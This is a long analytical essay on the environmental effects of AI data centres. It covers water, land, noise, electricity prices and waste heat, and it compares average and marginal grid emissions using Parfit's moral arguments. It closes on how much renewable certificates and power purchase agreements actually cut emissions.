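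The harm from mining is harder to measure. By a common industry estimate, a data centre contains about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, so a 1 GW cluster would need 27,000 tonnes, about a thousandth of what the world mines in a year. Ore is usually less than 1% copper, so producing that much means digging up several million tonnes of rock. Clean power adds to the mining. The IEA calculated in 2021 that an onshore wind farm needs nine times as much mineral material as a gas plant of the same capacity. But the metal has to be mined only once in decades, and much of it can be recycled, whereas a coal plant supplying 1 GW burns about 3.5 million tonnes of coal every year.

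### Water, land and noise

Much of a cluster's water use depends on its power source, though critics often present water as a harm separate from energy. Coal, gas and nuclear plants boil water to drive turbines and evaporate more to cool the steam. Morrison and colleagues' cluster in Texas had a closed cooling system that evaporated no water on site. All the water it used in operation went to generating its electricity, at 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour. At the same rate, a 1 GW cluster would use about 11 billion litres a year, as much as 100,000 Americans use at home.

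Wind and solar power would eliminate nearly all the water used to generate a cluster's electricity, but not every low-carbon source would. A review by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory found that nuclear plants with cooling towers typically evaporate about 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, against 0.75 for an efficient gas plant. An operator that switched from gas to nuclear power would nearly eliminate the carbon emissions from its electricity but more than triple the water used to generate it.

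Many data centres also cool themselves by evaporating water, and the amount they evaporate does not depend on the power source. An often-quoted industry average is 1.8 litres for each kilowatt-hour that the servers use, or about 13 billion litres a year for a 1 GW cluster. Operators can avoid this with closed systems and chillers, but chillers need more electricity, so saving water this way on a coal-heavy grid increases carbon emissions.

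*The carbon and water footprints of data centers* puts AI's water footprint in 2025 at 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres. A Cornell study from November 2025 projected that American AI servers could eventually use as much water each year as 10 million Americans, according to Inside Climate News' *‘It’s Not Too Late’*. These totals are modest on a national scale, since farms use far more, but the harm is local because water saved in a wet region cannot replace water taken from a dry valley. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a conflict in Santiago, Chile, where an environmental court ordered that the assessment of a planned data centre in the Cerrillos district consider climate change.

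In 2024, Virginia's legislative audit commission reviewed the world's largest concentration of data centres and found that most use no more water than a large office building, though a few use much more. It was more concerned about noise. Cooling fans run day and night, and nearly a third of the state's data centres are near homes. Residents told the commission that the hum affected their sleep and well-being, but nobody has reliably estimated how many people it harms or how badly. The hum is the same whether the electricity comes from wind or coal, but gas turbines on site make it worse.

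Clean power usually takes up more land. A 1 GW campus might cover four square kilometres. Supplying it entirely from solar farms would take about 4 GW of panels, since panels in a sunny place average about a quarter of their maximum output. Those panels would cover around 100 square kilometres, nearly the area of Paris. In a desert this may harm few people, though it can disturb wildlife. Wind farms spread over a larger area, but farmers can keep using nearly all of it.

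### Electricity bills and reliability

The harm Americans complain about most may be the cost of electricity. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available at peak demand. For the year beginning in June 2024, the price was about $29 per megawatt per day. It rose to $270 for the next year, and in the two auctions after that it reached the maximum PJM allowed, $329 and then $333.

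Monitoring Analytics, the company that watches the PJM market for abuses, reran the auctions without the demand from data centres. It concluded that data centres had added $23.1 billion over those three years, about half the total cost. Much of that demand was a forecast, which included some clusters that companies might never build. Customers pay for it anyway, because the auction buys capacity ahead of time. Spread evenly, the added cost comes to about $115 a year per person in the region, although businesses, including the data centres themselves, pay part of it.

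However, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found in 2025 that American states whose electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. A grid has large fixed costs, and a new customer helps to pay them. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and sells 10 TWh, so it charges customers 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the network. If a cluster buys another 5 TWh without needing new lines, the charge falls to 6.7 cents. If the utility has to spend another $1 billion a year to serve the cluster, the charge rises to 13.3 cents. The charge stays at 10 cents if the extra spending is $500 million a year, because the cluster then costs as much per kilowatt-hour to serve as the existing customers.

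The two findings are compatible because the Berkeley study covers years when many grids had spare capacity, whereas PJM's auctions reflect a region that is running short of it. The Virginia commission found both effects in one state. Data centres were paying their share of current costs, it concluded, but unconstrained growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, adjusted for inflation. Fortune adds that utility prices were rising well before the AI boom because the grid is old and expensive to maintain.

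Data centres can also make the grid less reliable. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 of them to switch to backup power at once. The grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand, and its operators had to cut generation quickly to keep the voltage under control. Fan (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to data centres clustering in a few places and going up faster than the lines and power stations needed to serve them. In Ireland they used 22% of metered electricity in 2024. Marciniak reports that the Irish regulator has changed its rules for connecting them, and that a shortage of grid capacity in parts of London has delayed new housing.

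None of this depends much on whether the electricity is clean. A cluster strains the grid by drawing power when demand is highest. An operator with contracts for enough wind power to cover a whole year's use still draws a gigawatt on a windless winter evening. It could help by using less at those times. Nicholas Institute (2025), a policy centre at Duke University, cites an estimate that American grids could take on nearly 100 GW of new large customers without costly upgrades if those customers occasionally cut back at the peak. Moving off the grid would also spare other customers higher bills, but in the United States it usually means burning gas on site, which harms people's lungs.

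We can roughly check whether this is "serious" in the sense the premise requires by comparing it with the damage to the climate. The EPA estimated in 2023 that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage. At that rate, the 25.7 million tonnes in the Harvard study do $4.9 billion of damage a year, while data centres added an average of $7.7 billion a year to the cost of PJM's auctions alone. The sums are not equivalent, because most of the PJM money passes from electricity customers to the owners of power stations, so the loss is largely offset by a gain, as climate damage is not. But a transfer from ordinary households to power companies still affects others, and the effect on a poor family is serious. The premise that the serious harms all come from generation is therefore too strong.

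### Waste heat

Even clean electricity ends up as heat. A 1 GW campus covering four square kilometres releases about 250 watts per square metre, slightly more than an average square metre of the Earth absorbs from the sun. That can warm the surroundings, but it matters little for the planet. Data centres use about 0.055 terawatts (TW; 1 TW is 1,000 GW) of the roughly 20 TW that humanity uses, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight.

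The effect on temperature follows from the physics of radiation. The Earth loses heat to space at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so for small changes

percentage rise in temperature ≈ ¼ × percentage rise in heat to be lost

Human energy use is 20 TW, or 0.017% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Raising the 255 kelvin at which the Earth radiates to space by a quarter of that percentage gives a warming of about a hundredth of a degree. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour might double or triple it. Greenhouse gases and other human changes to the atmosphere add about 1,500 TW, or 75 times as much as human energy use.

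Continued growth would eventually close that gap. At 2% a year, the rate Hall wants to restore, energy use doubles every 35 years and would reach 1,500 TW in about 220 years. Waste heat alone would then warm the planet as strongly as humanity's changes to the atmosphere do now, even if nobody had burned any coal or gas in the meantime, so the amount of energy used would matter in its own right.

Even so, the limit depends partly on the source. A nuclear reactor turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so each kilowatt-hour adds about 3 kilowatt-hours of new heat to the environment. A fusion plant that boiled water would be similar. Wind turbines add almost none, because the wind's energy would have turned into heat anyway. Solar panels add little where they cover dark roofs. In a pale desert, which would otherwise reflect a third of the sunlight, they may add about as much heat as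 they produce electricity, still well below the nuclear figure. Coal and gas are by far the worst. Zhang and Caldeira calculated in 2015 that within two months the carbon dioxide from burning them has trapped more heat than the burning released.

### What follows from the formula

Emissions equal energy use multiplied by carbon intensity, so the amount of energy used matters unless the intensity is zero. Otherwise, doubling energy use doubles the damage from emissions. No power source yet has zero carbon intensity, and the chips for each megawatt add further emissions. The weak reading of the sourcing argument allows for this, but the strong reading does not, because it holds that only carbon intensity matters.

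If energy use rises by a fraction *g* in a year, emissions fall only if carbon intensity falls by more than *g*/(1 + *g*). The world's data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, so their carbon intensity would have had to fall by 14.5% to keep emissions level. Data centres devoted mainly to AI used 50% more, so theirs would have had to fall by a third. Few large grids have ever cut their carbon intensity that fast.

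Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, examined how much of the future damage from data centres in the United States will come from building more of them and how much from building them in different places. They counted damage from both carbon emissions and local air pollution, using a list of past, present and announced sites. emLab's *Mapping the environmental costs of U.S. data centers*, which describes the same project, gives an expected average of 65 new data centres a month between 2026 and 2030, up from 7 a month between 2010 and 2025. Growth in power use accounts for about 97% of the projected rise in damage between 2024 and 2030.

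Location could still matter a great deal, as the Harvard comparison of Wyoming and Oregon suggests. But the sites that companies have announced are not, on the whole, in cleaner places than existing ones, so the amount of energy used drives the projected increase.

Better choices would reduce the problem but not remove it. The Cornell team projected that American AI servers will emit between 24 and 44 million tonnes a year by 2030. The Next Web's *How many cars' worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?* corrects a widespread report that this equals the emissions of 24 million cars; the researchers' figure was 5 to 10 million. Oxford's Environmental Change Institute notes that even if operators followed the best practice in the study, they might still need to offset the remaining emissions with the equivalent of 28 GW of wind power or 43 GW of solar. The more electricity the servers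 use, the more wind and solar capacity must be built to offset their emissions.

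## Which power plants answer the extra demand

The third premise of the sourcing argument is that an operator can choose clean generation and that its choice changes what power stations generate. The simplest way to choose clean power is to build on a grid that already has plenty of it, but whether this reduces emissions depends on how the grid responds when a large new customer connects.

### Dispatch and the marginal plant

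Most grids can store only a little electricity, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. Grid controllers rank the available plants by the cost of generating a little more electricity from each, then call on them from the cheapest upwards until supply meets demand. Engineers call this dispatch and the ranking the merit order. Wind and solar farms come first because they burn no fuel, followed by nuclear plants, whose fuel is cheap. Then come coal plants and efficient gas plants, in an order that depends on fuel prices. The least efficient gas turbines usually come last.

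The marginal plant is the last plant that grid controllers need in a given hour. It still has room to produce more, so it supplies the extra power when a cluster switches on. The cheaper plants are already producing all they can, and the wind limits what a wind farm can produce. Dams are a partial exception, since they can release more water at any time. But water released today cannot generate power next week, when a gas plant may have to make up for it.

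To find the marginal plant, one compares the grid with the cluster to the same grid without it and sees which plants run more. This takes a model, because nobody can observe both grids. Finding out where the cluster's electricity came from is a different problem. Nobody can trace it, so assigning plants to customers requires a convention. In *Cambium 2024 Scenario Descriptions and Documentation*, which describes a US government laboratory's projections of the American grid, Gagnon, Sanchez Perez and colleagues (2025) assume that power mixes perfectly wherever lines meet, but they warn that this assumption does not suit every analysis.

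### Average and marginal intensity

A grid's average intensity is its total emissions divided by its total generation. Its marginal intensity is the extra emissions caused by extra demand, divided by the extra generation.

Suppose a grid generates 10 GW around the clock. Nuclear plants and wind farms supply 6 GW, and gas plants that emit 400 grams per kilowatt-hour supply the other 4 GW. If we ignore the clean plants' small life-cycle emissions, the grid's average intensity is 40% of 400, or 160 grams per kilowatt-hour. When an operator connects a 1 GW cluster, the clean plants are already producing all they can, so the gas plants increase their output to 5 GW. Every kilowatt-hour the cluster uses therefore adds 400 grams of emissions.

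| | Before the cluster | With the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Clean generation | 6 GW | 6 GW |
| Gas generation | 4 GW | 5 GW |
| Emissions per year | 14.0 million tonnes | 17.5 million tonnes |
| Average intensity | 160 g/kWh | 182 g/kWh |
| Emissions of the original customers, at the average | 14.0 million tonnes | 15.9 million tonnes |
| Emissions of the cluster, at the average | none | 1.6 million tonnes |

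The cluster adds 3.5 million tonnes of emissions a year, but if every customer counts its emissions at the grid's average, the cluster's operator reports only 1.6 million. The other 1.9 million tonnes appear in the figures of the original customers, who are using the same amount of electricity as before.

### The short run: existing plants run harder

Gagnon and colleagues distinguish two marginal emission rates. The short-run rate is how much more the marginal power plant emits to meet extra demand, assuming the existing set of plants stays fixed. The long-run rate also includes the effect of plants that companies build or close because of the change in demand.

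Short-run marginal emission rates in the United States are well above the average. EPA's *eGRID2023 Summary Tables* (2025) give an average of about 350 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for 2023, and about 632 grams for plants that do not always run at full output. Analysts often use the higher figure as a rough guide to the short-run marginal rate, because those plants can adjust their output when demand changes. The gap is wider in the region covering Virginia and the Carolinas, where the figures are 268 and 584 grams. At the national marginal figure, the 82 TWh that the Harvard team assigned to America's largest data centres would account for about 52 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with 25.7 million at average rates. The 52 million is a rough estimate of how much emissions would fall at first if the data centres shut down.

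A more detailed estimate covers PJM, the grid that serves northern Virginia's data centres. Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, took 682 of PJM's fossil-fuel generating units, with their measured emission rates and 2025 running hours, and put them in merit order. They then calculated which units would respond in each hour if a data centre raised its demand by between 50 megawatts and 1 gigawatt. In January, the region's average intensity was 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, but an extra 100 megawatts of demand caused 650. In July the figures were 360 and 690. Counting the data centre's emissions at the average would assign other customers 47% to 59% of the emissions it caused, depending on the month. The gap was widest in spring and autumn, when demand is low and nuclear and renewable plants supply more of the total, but gas and coal plants still respond to any increase.

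These marginal figures are probably too high. Shi and Yan's model has no transmission lines, and it makes coal the marginal fuel in 45% to 49% of hours in January and July. PJM publishes its own estimate every five minutes, and at Ashburn, in the middle of Virginia's data centres, it was in the range typical of coal in only 21% of intervals in January and 28% in July. Combining PJM's shares with typical emission rates gives a marginal intensity of roughly 500 to 550 grams, still about 50% above the average.

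A large cluster can also need more power than the marginal plant has to spare. At nine in the morning on 20 January 2025, the marginal unit in Shi and Yan's model was a coal unit that emitted 960 grams per kilowatt-hour and could supply only another 47.5 megawatts. A data centre that added 100 megawatts would have drawn the rest from a gas unit emitting 400 grams, for a blend of about 660. The marginal rate would have overestimated emissions in that case, but it can also underestimate them. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025) reports simulations that added a 200-megawatt load to a model of the western American grid. In total, emissions rose by 14% more than the marginal rates implied.

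The grid can sometimes meet extra demand with little pollution. In California, solar power can supply so much of the midday demand that average carbon intensity falls to about 60 grams per kilowatt-hour, according to Huang, Deb and Zareipour (2026) in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*. When solar farms are cutting their output because demand is too low, meeting extra demand uses almost no fuel. A cluster that runs day and night draws power during some of those hours, but also in the evening, when gas plants take over.

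A cleaner grid does not necessarily have lower marginal emissions, which are the emissions from each extra unit of demand. Stephen Holland and colleagues found in 2022 that marginal emissions in the United States had been rising while average emissions fell. A new wind farm lowers the average as soon as it opens, but as long as a fossil plant covers the last part of the load, that plant will burn more fuel to meet extra demand.

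### The long run: what companies build or keep open

A cluster runs for years, and utilities plan for it before it opens. Gagnon and colleagues recommend using the long-run rate throughout for demand that planners expected. For unexpected demand, they suggest the short-run rate for the first several years and the long-run rate after that. The long-run rate is often lower because some of the new plants will be wind and solar farms, but it can be higher if the demand keeps old coal plants open.

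Recent models of the United States power system mostly show gas plants supplying the new demand. *Impact of Data Center Load on Co-Optimized Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning* (2026) adds 500 megawatts of data centres to a small grid with a peak demand of about 2,900 megawatts. The addition changed the cheapest plan from strengthening a transmission line to building a 400-megawatt gas plant. Existing wind and solar farms were already selling nearly everything they produced, so plants that burn fuel supplied almost all the extra power.

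*Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) models a Texas-like grid from 2025 to 2031, and gas again supplies the steady demand. But when gas plants take four years to build instead of three, the cheapest mix shifts towards wind and new transmission lines. The model sets no limit on carbon emissions, so cost and construction time decide the outcome. Long waits for gas turbines could therefore make the long-run margin cleaner.

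If efficient gas plants supplied all the new power, the long-run rate would be about 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the figure in the worked example. The IEA projects a cleaner mix worldwide, according to Huang and colleagues. It expects renewables to meet 45% of the extra demand from data centres through 2035, gas 25% and nuclear 20%. If coal supplies the remaining tenth, the mix would emit about 190 grams. However, the forecast covers all the supply that data centres will use, and some of those wind farms and reactors might open even without the extra demand.

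Recent evidence is less encouraging than the forecast. American power generation rose by 3% in 2025, generation from coal by 13%, and the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions by 4%, according to ADI Analytics' *Grid realities* (2026), a consultancy's summary of government figures. Taken at face value, these figures imply that each added kilowatt-hour produced about 470 grams of carbon dioxide, a third more than the average. This measure is crude because gas became more expensive that year, which made utilities burn more coal regardless of demand. Data centres were also only one source of the growth.

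Demand is also delaying the closure of coal plants. Steve Piper of S&P Global Energy told Spotlight PA (2026) that he still expected coal to decline over time, but more slowly because of the AI boom. Huang and colleagues note that the Virginia utility Dominion Energy has warned that growth in demand from data centres and others could delay the retirement of some fossil plants. Marciniak describes similar planning in Georgia. Politics has also delayed closures. In 2025 the Department of Energy ordered five coal plants to stay open past their retirement dates, though the effect on emissions that year was fairly small, according to E&E News' *Coal is booming. Here's what it means for climate pollution*.

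Plants built for a cluster may also outlast it. AI chips are out of date within about five years, whereas a gas plant can run for 30 or 40. If the cluster's operator leaves after ten years, the utility will still own the plant and will run it whenever it is cheaper than the alternatives. The cluster can therefore lead to emissions that nobody will count as the operator's.

### A share of the total or the difference made

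The operator in the worked example could correctly report either 1.6 or 3.5 million tonnes, depending on whether the moral question is about its share of the emissions that everyone on the grid causes together or the difference it makes to that total.

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues against judging an act by the person's share of the total benefit. In his example, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. Four people are on their way, and a fifth is deciding whether to join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If all five go to the mine, each one's share is twenty lives saved. That is more than ten, so on what Parfit calls the share-of-the-total view, the fifth person should go to the mine. But the miners will survive either way, and the other ten will die if the fifth person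 joins the four. Parfit concludes that we should judge an act by how the outcome would differ if the person acted otherwise.

Counting emissions at a grid's average rate applies the share-of-the-total view to electricity, and it can mislead an operator in the same way. Suppose the operator is choosing between the example grid and one that runs entirely on gas. At each grid's average rate, the cluster would account for 1.6 million tonnes a year on the cleaner grid and 3.5 million on the other. Choosing the cleaner grid would seem to save 1.9 million tonnes a year, but it would save nothing because gas plants would burn the same extra fuel in either place. The fifth rescuer's trip to the mine likewise saves no additional lives.

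*The Environmental Potential of Hyper-Scale Data Centers* (2020) describes a simulation in which moving 80 megawatts of computing from regions with a high average carbon intensity to regions with a lower one increased total emissions. The comparison between training GPT-3 and training BLOOM also calls for caution, because it used grid averages. France, where BLOOM was trained, exports a lot of power, so when a computer there uses more, neighbouring countries may receive less and burn gas to make up for it. The difference in emissions is real in hours when French reactors have output to spare.

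Specialists in life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, have long argued over the same choice, between methods they call attributional and consequential. Schaubroeck (2023), in *Relevance of attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*, adopts definitions from a United Nations report. An attributional assessment estimates what portion of the world's environmental burdens belongs to a product, and a consequential one estimates the burdens that follow from a decision. In attributional assessment, the portions of all final products must add up to the world total. Company carbon reports are mostly attributional.

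That rule is the best argument for shares. Applying the marginal 400 grams per kilowatt-hour to all 11 GW of demand on the example grid gives 38.5 million tonnes, more than twice the 17.5 million that the grid emits. Parfit accepts the equivalent result for rescuers. If exactly four people can come to the mine and the lift needs all four, each counts as saving all hundred miners. He sees nothing wrong with this, because each saves them with the others' help, and the number only has to guide a choice.

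He is right about choices, but shares have other uses. The carbon budget that worries Shue is a fixed total, and nobody can divide it using figures that add up to more than twice actual emissions. A carbon tax that raises a set sum also needs shares, as does a treaty that assigns each country a limit.

Counting the difference each user makes to emissions also does not make newcomers more to blame. If a 1 GW aluminium smelter that had been on the grid for fifty years closed, emissions would also fall by 3.5 million tonnes a year, although critics tend to treat only the cluster as extra demand. Anyone who thinks the cluster should answer for more than the smelter needs another reason, such as the smelter's usefulness or the fact that its workers have built their lives around it.

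Ekvall, Tillman and Molander (2005), in *Normative ethics and methodology for life cycle assessment*, connect the two methods to different moral theories. Their example is a conference site with its own hydropower, which is very clean if judged by its supply. But if the site used less, it could send the power it saved to the grid, where a fossil plant might burn less fuel. Ekvall and colleagues think that decisions based on shares can have bad environmental results, while decisions based on consequences can seem unfair and produce a worse system overall. They consider neither method superior and advise choosing the one that fits the question.

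Schaubroeck takes a firmer view and wants standards to give consequential methods more weight. He connects consequential assessment with consequentialism, the theory that judges actions by their results, and attributional assessment partly with rule-based ethics. He points out that society has never accepted the particular rules attributional assessment uses, though rules can be a good basis for judging people.

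The sourcing argument depends on what the operator's choice changes, and a low share of a grid's emissions cannot show that the choice changes anything. The right test of the third premise is therefore the difference the choice makes, even if shares are better for dividing up a carbon budget.

An operator that wants to know what difference its cluster makes has to include not only the short-run emissions but also what its demand will lead others to build, which is the hardest part to estimate. In the short run, the operator in the example causes the same 400 grams of emissions whether it uses the grid or burns gas in its own plant beside the cluster. But demand on a grid may lead utilities to build wind farms and reactors over the following decade, and the output of the gas plants can fall as these start running, while a cluster tied to its own gas plant would go on burning gas.

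### Whether one customer can make a difference

Operators might object that the power grid and the climate are too large for any single customer to make a difference. When somebody boils a kettle, no grid controller notices, and nobody builds or closes a power plant because of it.

Parfit rejects this reasoning even for kettles, because he thinks it is a mistake to ignore a tiny chance of a large effect. A voter in a US presidential election may have only one chance in a hundred million of deciding it, but if the better candidate's victory would benefit two hundred million people, the expected benefit can still make voting worthwhile.

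Utilities build power plants in large units. Suppose a utility adds gas plants 400 megawatts at a time. A customer who needs 100 megawatts may change nothing, or may cause the utility to build another plant. If nobody knows how close the utility is to needing one, the chance that this customer causes it is about one in four. On average, the customer is therefore responsible for a quarter of 400 megawatts, or 100 megawatts of new capacity, which is as much as it uses.

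A gigawatt customer would certainly make the same utility build two more plants, with an even chance of needing a third. In Shi and Yan's model, supplying an extra gigawatt typically takes six existing generating units in January and nine in July. Utilities also name such customers in their plans, as when Entergy proposed new gas plants in Louisiana to serve a Meta campus.

The objection is stronger when applied to the effect on the climate. The example cluster's 3.5 million tonnes are about a hundredth of one percent of what the world emits from fossil fuels each year, and no flood or heatwave victim could trace a loss to the cluster. Parfit replies with another thought experiment. A thousand people each have a pint of water, and a thousand wounded men are lying thirsty in the desert. If the people with water pour their pints into a cart that shares the water equally among the men, each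 pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint more, which he may not even notice. They clearly should still contribute, because together the pints relieve terrible thirst.

Emissions have a small effect on each person, but they affect billions of people, so the total harm can be large. At the EPA's estimate of $190 a tonne, the cluster's carbon dioxide does about $670 million of damage a year, which is more than all but a few single company decisions do.

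A better objection is that a rival would have built the cluster anyway. This is often plausible when chips are scarce, because another company will buy the chips that the first one does not. Parfit's own rule then seems to excuse the operator, since its choice makes no difference to the outcome. But Parfit adds a principle that rules out this excuse. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference. Parfit holds that each still acts wrongly, because the act is "one of a set of acts that together harm other people".

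Philosophers disagree about whether Parfit can hold this principle and also reject the share-of-the-total view. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), an article in the journal *Utilitas*, the philosopher Ben Eggleston thinks the principle commits Parfit to saying that merely taking part in a harmful group can matter morally. Eggleston argues that this contradicts Parfit's reasons for rejecting the share-of-the-total view. If taking part counts, the fifth rescuer might deserve some credit for standing on the platform. The article defends a reading of Parfit that avoids the contradiction.

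The sourcing argument can be made without settling the dispute. If the supply of chips fixes how much computing the world does, an operator that holds back barely changes how much electricity clusters use in total. But whichever company gets the chips still decides where to put them and how to power them. The excuse that a rival would do the same is therefore weaker for the source of the power than for the amount, unless the rival would also have chosen the same source. That helps the sourcing argument only if an operator can choose its power in a way that changes what gets built or burned, and building on a grid with a low average carbon intensity often doesn't do that.

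## What buying clean power changes

Few operators choose a site for its grid alone. They build where they can get a connection quickly, buy clean power under contract, and call their clusters 100% renewable on that basis. The third premise of the sourcing argument is that an operator's choice changes what power stations generate, and a contract alone is not enough to establish that.

Whether a purchase of clean power reduces emissions depends mostly on three properties. Additionality means the purchase causes clean generation that would not otherwise exist. Delivery means the clean plant feeds the same grid as the cluster, so its output can replace that of the plants that would otherwise serve the cluster. Hourly matching means the plant generates power in the same hours the cluster uses it, rather than only matching the cluster's total use over a year. An old dam beside a cluster can provide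 delivery and hourly matching but not additionality, while a new solar farm on the other side of the continent may provide only additionality.

### What each purchase pays for

The cheapest option is a renewable energy certificate. In the United States, the owner of a wind or solar farm receives one for each megawatt-hour the farm generates, and can sell it with the electricity or separately, in which case it is called "unbundled". An operator that buys unbundled certificates still takes ordinary power from its utility, and pays the farm's owner a little extra for the right to describe that power as renewable.

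A cluster drawing 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. At $3 a certificate, a plausible recent price, covering that use would cost $2.6 million, while the electricity itself might cost $50 million. The owner of an existing wind or solar farm will run it with or without the extra $3, and a bank is unlikely to finance a new farm because of it. The certificate can also come from another region and from any hour of the year. In its usual form it therefore offers none of the three properties. Microsoft has paused its purchases, and its *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026) calls the certificates "non-additional".

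A power purchase agreement helps finance a plant, because the operator commits to a price for the plant's output for ten or twenty years and the developer can borrow against that income. Huang and colleagues distinguish physical agreements, in which the plant sends power to the data centre through the local network, from virtual ones, in which the plant may be far away and the two sides exchange payments instead of power. Suppose a virtual agreement sets a price of $50 per megawatt-hour. If the market price at the wind farm is $30, the operator pays the farm $20 per megawatt-hour, and if it is $70, the farm pays the operator $20. The farm's owner earns $50 either way, while the operator usually gets the certificates and still buys its electricity from its local supplier.

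Large technology companies mostly use virtual power purchase agreements, which supply the cluster's grid only if the plant is on it. Neither virtual nor physical agreements fully match the cluster's hourly use, because the operator pays for whatever power the wind or sun provides. An agreement plausibly adds clean power when the operator signs it before construction starts, though another buyer might have signed instead.

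In many American states one utility has a monopoly in each area, so an operator cannot buy directly from a power plant. Some utilities offer large customers a special tariff instead. These tariffs can range from ones that pay only for certificates to one that Nevada's regulators approved in 2025, under which the utility NV Energy buys 115 megawatts from a new geothermal plant and Google covers the extra cost. A geothermal plant runs day and night, so this purchase comes close to offering all three properties.

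An operator can also pay for a clean plant beside the cluster, which can deliver its power without the grid. Huang and colleagues describe a partnership that Google formed in 2024 with the developer Intersect Power and the investor TPG Rise Climate to put gigawatt-scale data centres next to new renewable plants and batteries. The plant has to be new for the purchase to be additional, so buying power from an existing nuclear station does not qualify.

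| Purchase | What the money pays for | Additional | Same grid | Same hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbundled certificates | The right to claim power from a plant that would run anyway | Rarely | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Virtual purchase agreement | A steady income for a plant that may be far away | Often plausible | Only if the plant is nearby | Partly |
| Physical purchase agreement | The output of a plant on a connected grid | Often plausible | Usually | Partly |
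| Utility tariff | Whatever the utility buys for the customer | Depends on the tariff | Usually | Depends on the plant |
| Clean plant beside the site | The plant itself, and often batteries | Yes, if it is new | Yes | As far as the batteries allow |

### Two figures for the same electricity

These purchases matter for a company's reputation because of how companies count emissions. Most follow the accounting rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which classify emissions from purchased electricity, heat and cooling as "Scope 2". GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains that the 2015 guidance asks for two Scope 2 figures. The location-based figure multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average emissions per unit of electricity on the grids it uses. The market-based figure depends on the company's contracts, so power covered by wind or solar certificates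 counts as zero emissions.

Location-based and market-based emissions can differ widely. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 12.0 million tonnes of location-based emissions for the year to June 2025, but only 2.7 million tonnes on the market basis. A year earlier the figures were 10.0 million and 0.26 million. The location-based figure rose by 21%, roughly what one would expect from a company building many data centres, while the market-based figure rose tenfold.

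Microsoft says that pausing unbundled certificates raised its reported emissions, but its electricity did not become ten times dirtier. Those certificates were not additional, so power stations would have burned about the same fuel with or without them. The previous year's very low figure gave the company credit for a change that had not happened.

The location-based figure has the opposite fault, because it gives no credit even for a contract that gets a new wind farm built on the same grid. Neither figure measures how much a purchase changes emissions, which depends on the plants whose output changes as a result, not on the grid average. Microsoft estimates in *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative* that its renewable purchases have cut its reported emissions by 25 million tons, but the effect on the atmosphere could be much smaller.

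### A constant load and a solar farm

To see what a good contract achieves, suppose a cluster draws a constant 100 megawatts, or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Its operator signs a contract with a new 400-megawatt solar farm on the same grid. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the farm runs at full output for six hours a day and then stops, so it also generates 2,400 megawatt-hours. The operator can say that its power is 100% renewable.

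During the six sunny hours, the cluster uses 600 megawatt-hours and the other 1,800 go to other customers. During the remaining eighteen hours, the cluster draws 1,800 megawatt-hours from other plants, which is 75% of its daily use.

The midday surplus can still cancel the emissions from the night, if it makes some other plant burn less fuel. The cluster causes 600 megawatt-hours of extra generation by day and 1,800 by night, and the farm replaces 2,400 by day. If *d* and *n* are the marginal intensities by day and night, in tonnes per megawatt-hour, then

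net emissions per day = 600*d* + 1,800*n* − 2,400*d* = 1,800 × (*n* − *d*)

The emissions cancel when the marginal plant emits as much per megawatt-hour at midday as at night. The table applies the formula to three grids, using 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour for gas and 0.9 for coal, and ignoring emissions from making the panels.

| Marginal plant at midday | Marginal plant at night | Cluster without the farm | Cluster with the farm |
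|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Gas | 960 tonnes a day | 0 |
| Gas | Coal | 1,860 tonnes a day | 900 tonnes a day |
| Solar that the grid is already wasting | Gas | 720 tonnes a day | 720 tonnes a day |

On the grid that always has gas at the margin, the claim of clean power is true in the sense that matters for the climate, even though three-quarters of the cluster's electricity comes from other plants. On the grid that already has more solar power than it can use at midday, the farm cuts no emissions, because its output only adds to the waste. A congested power line between the farm and its customers would have the same effect. Most grids fall between these two. If a grid wastes solar power for two of the six sunny hours and has gas at the margin otherwise, the farm cuts the cluster's emissions from 880 to 240 tonnes a day.

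All of this assumes that the farm exists because of the operator's contract. If it would have opened anyway, the cluster's emissions are those in the column without the farm.

Batteries could store the daytime surplus for use at night. The operator would need to store 1,800 megawatt-hours, and since batteries typically lose around 15% of what they take in, it would need about 450 megawatts of panels instead of 400. Huang and colleagues mention a battery that Meta is installing beside a solar farm in New Mexico. It can supply 50 megawatts for four hours, or 200 megawatt-hours, which is a ninth of what this fairly small cluster needs for one night. Getting through a cloudy week would take more storage still.

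### The timing wedge

Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), of Stony Brook University, develop a theory of this mismatch and try to measure its effects in *Certificates without Electrons*. They use the term "timing wedge" for the average amount of power that a cluster uses beyond what its clean supply provides at that moment. In the solar example, the wedge is 1,800 megawatt-hours a day. They prove that if clean supply equals consumption over the year, the wedge must equal the surplus in the other hours, so the wedge can be zero only if the surplus is too.

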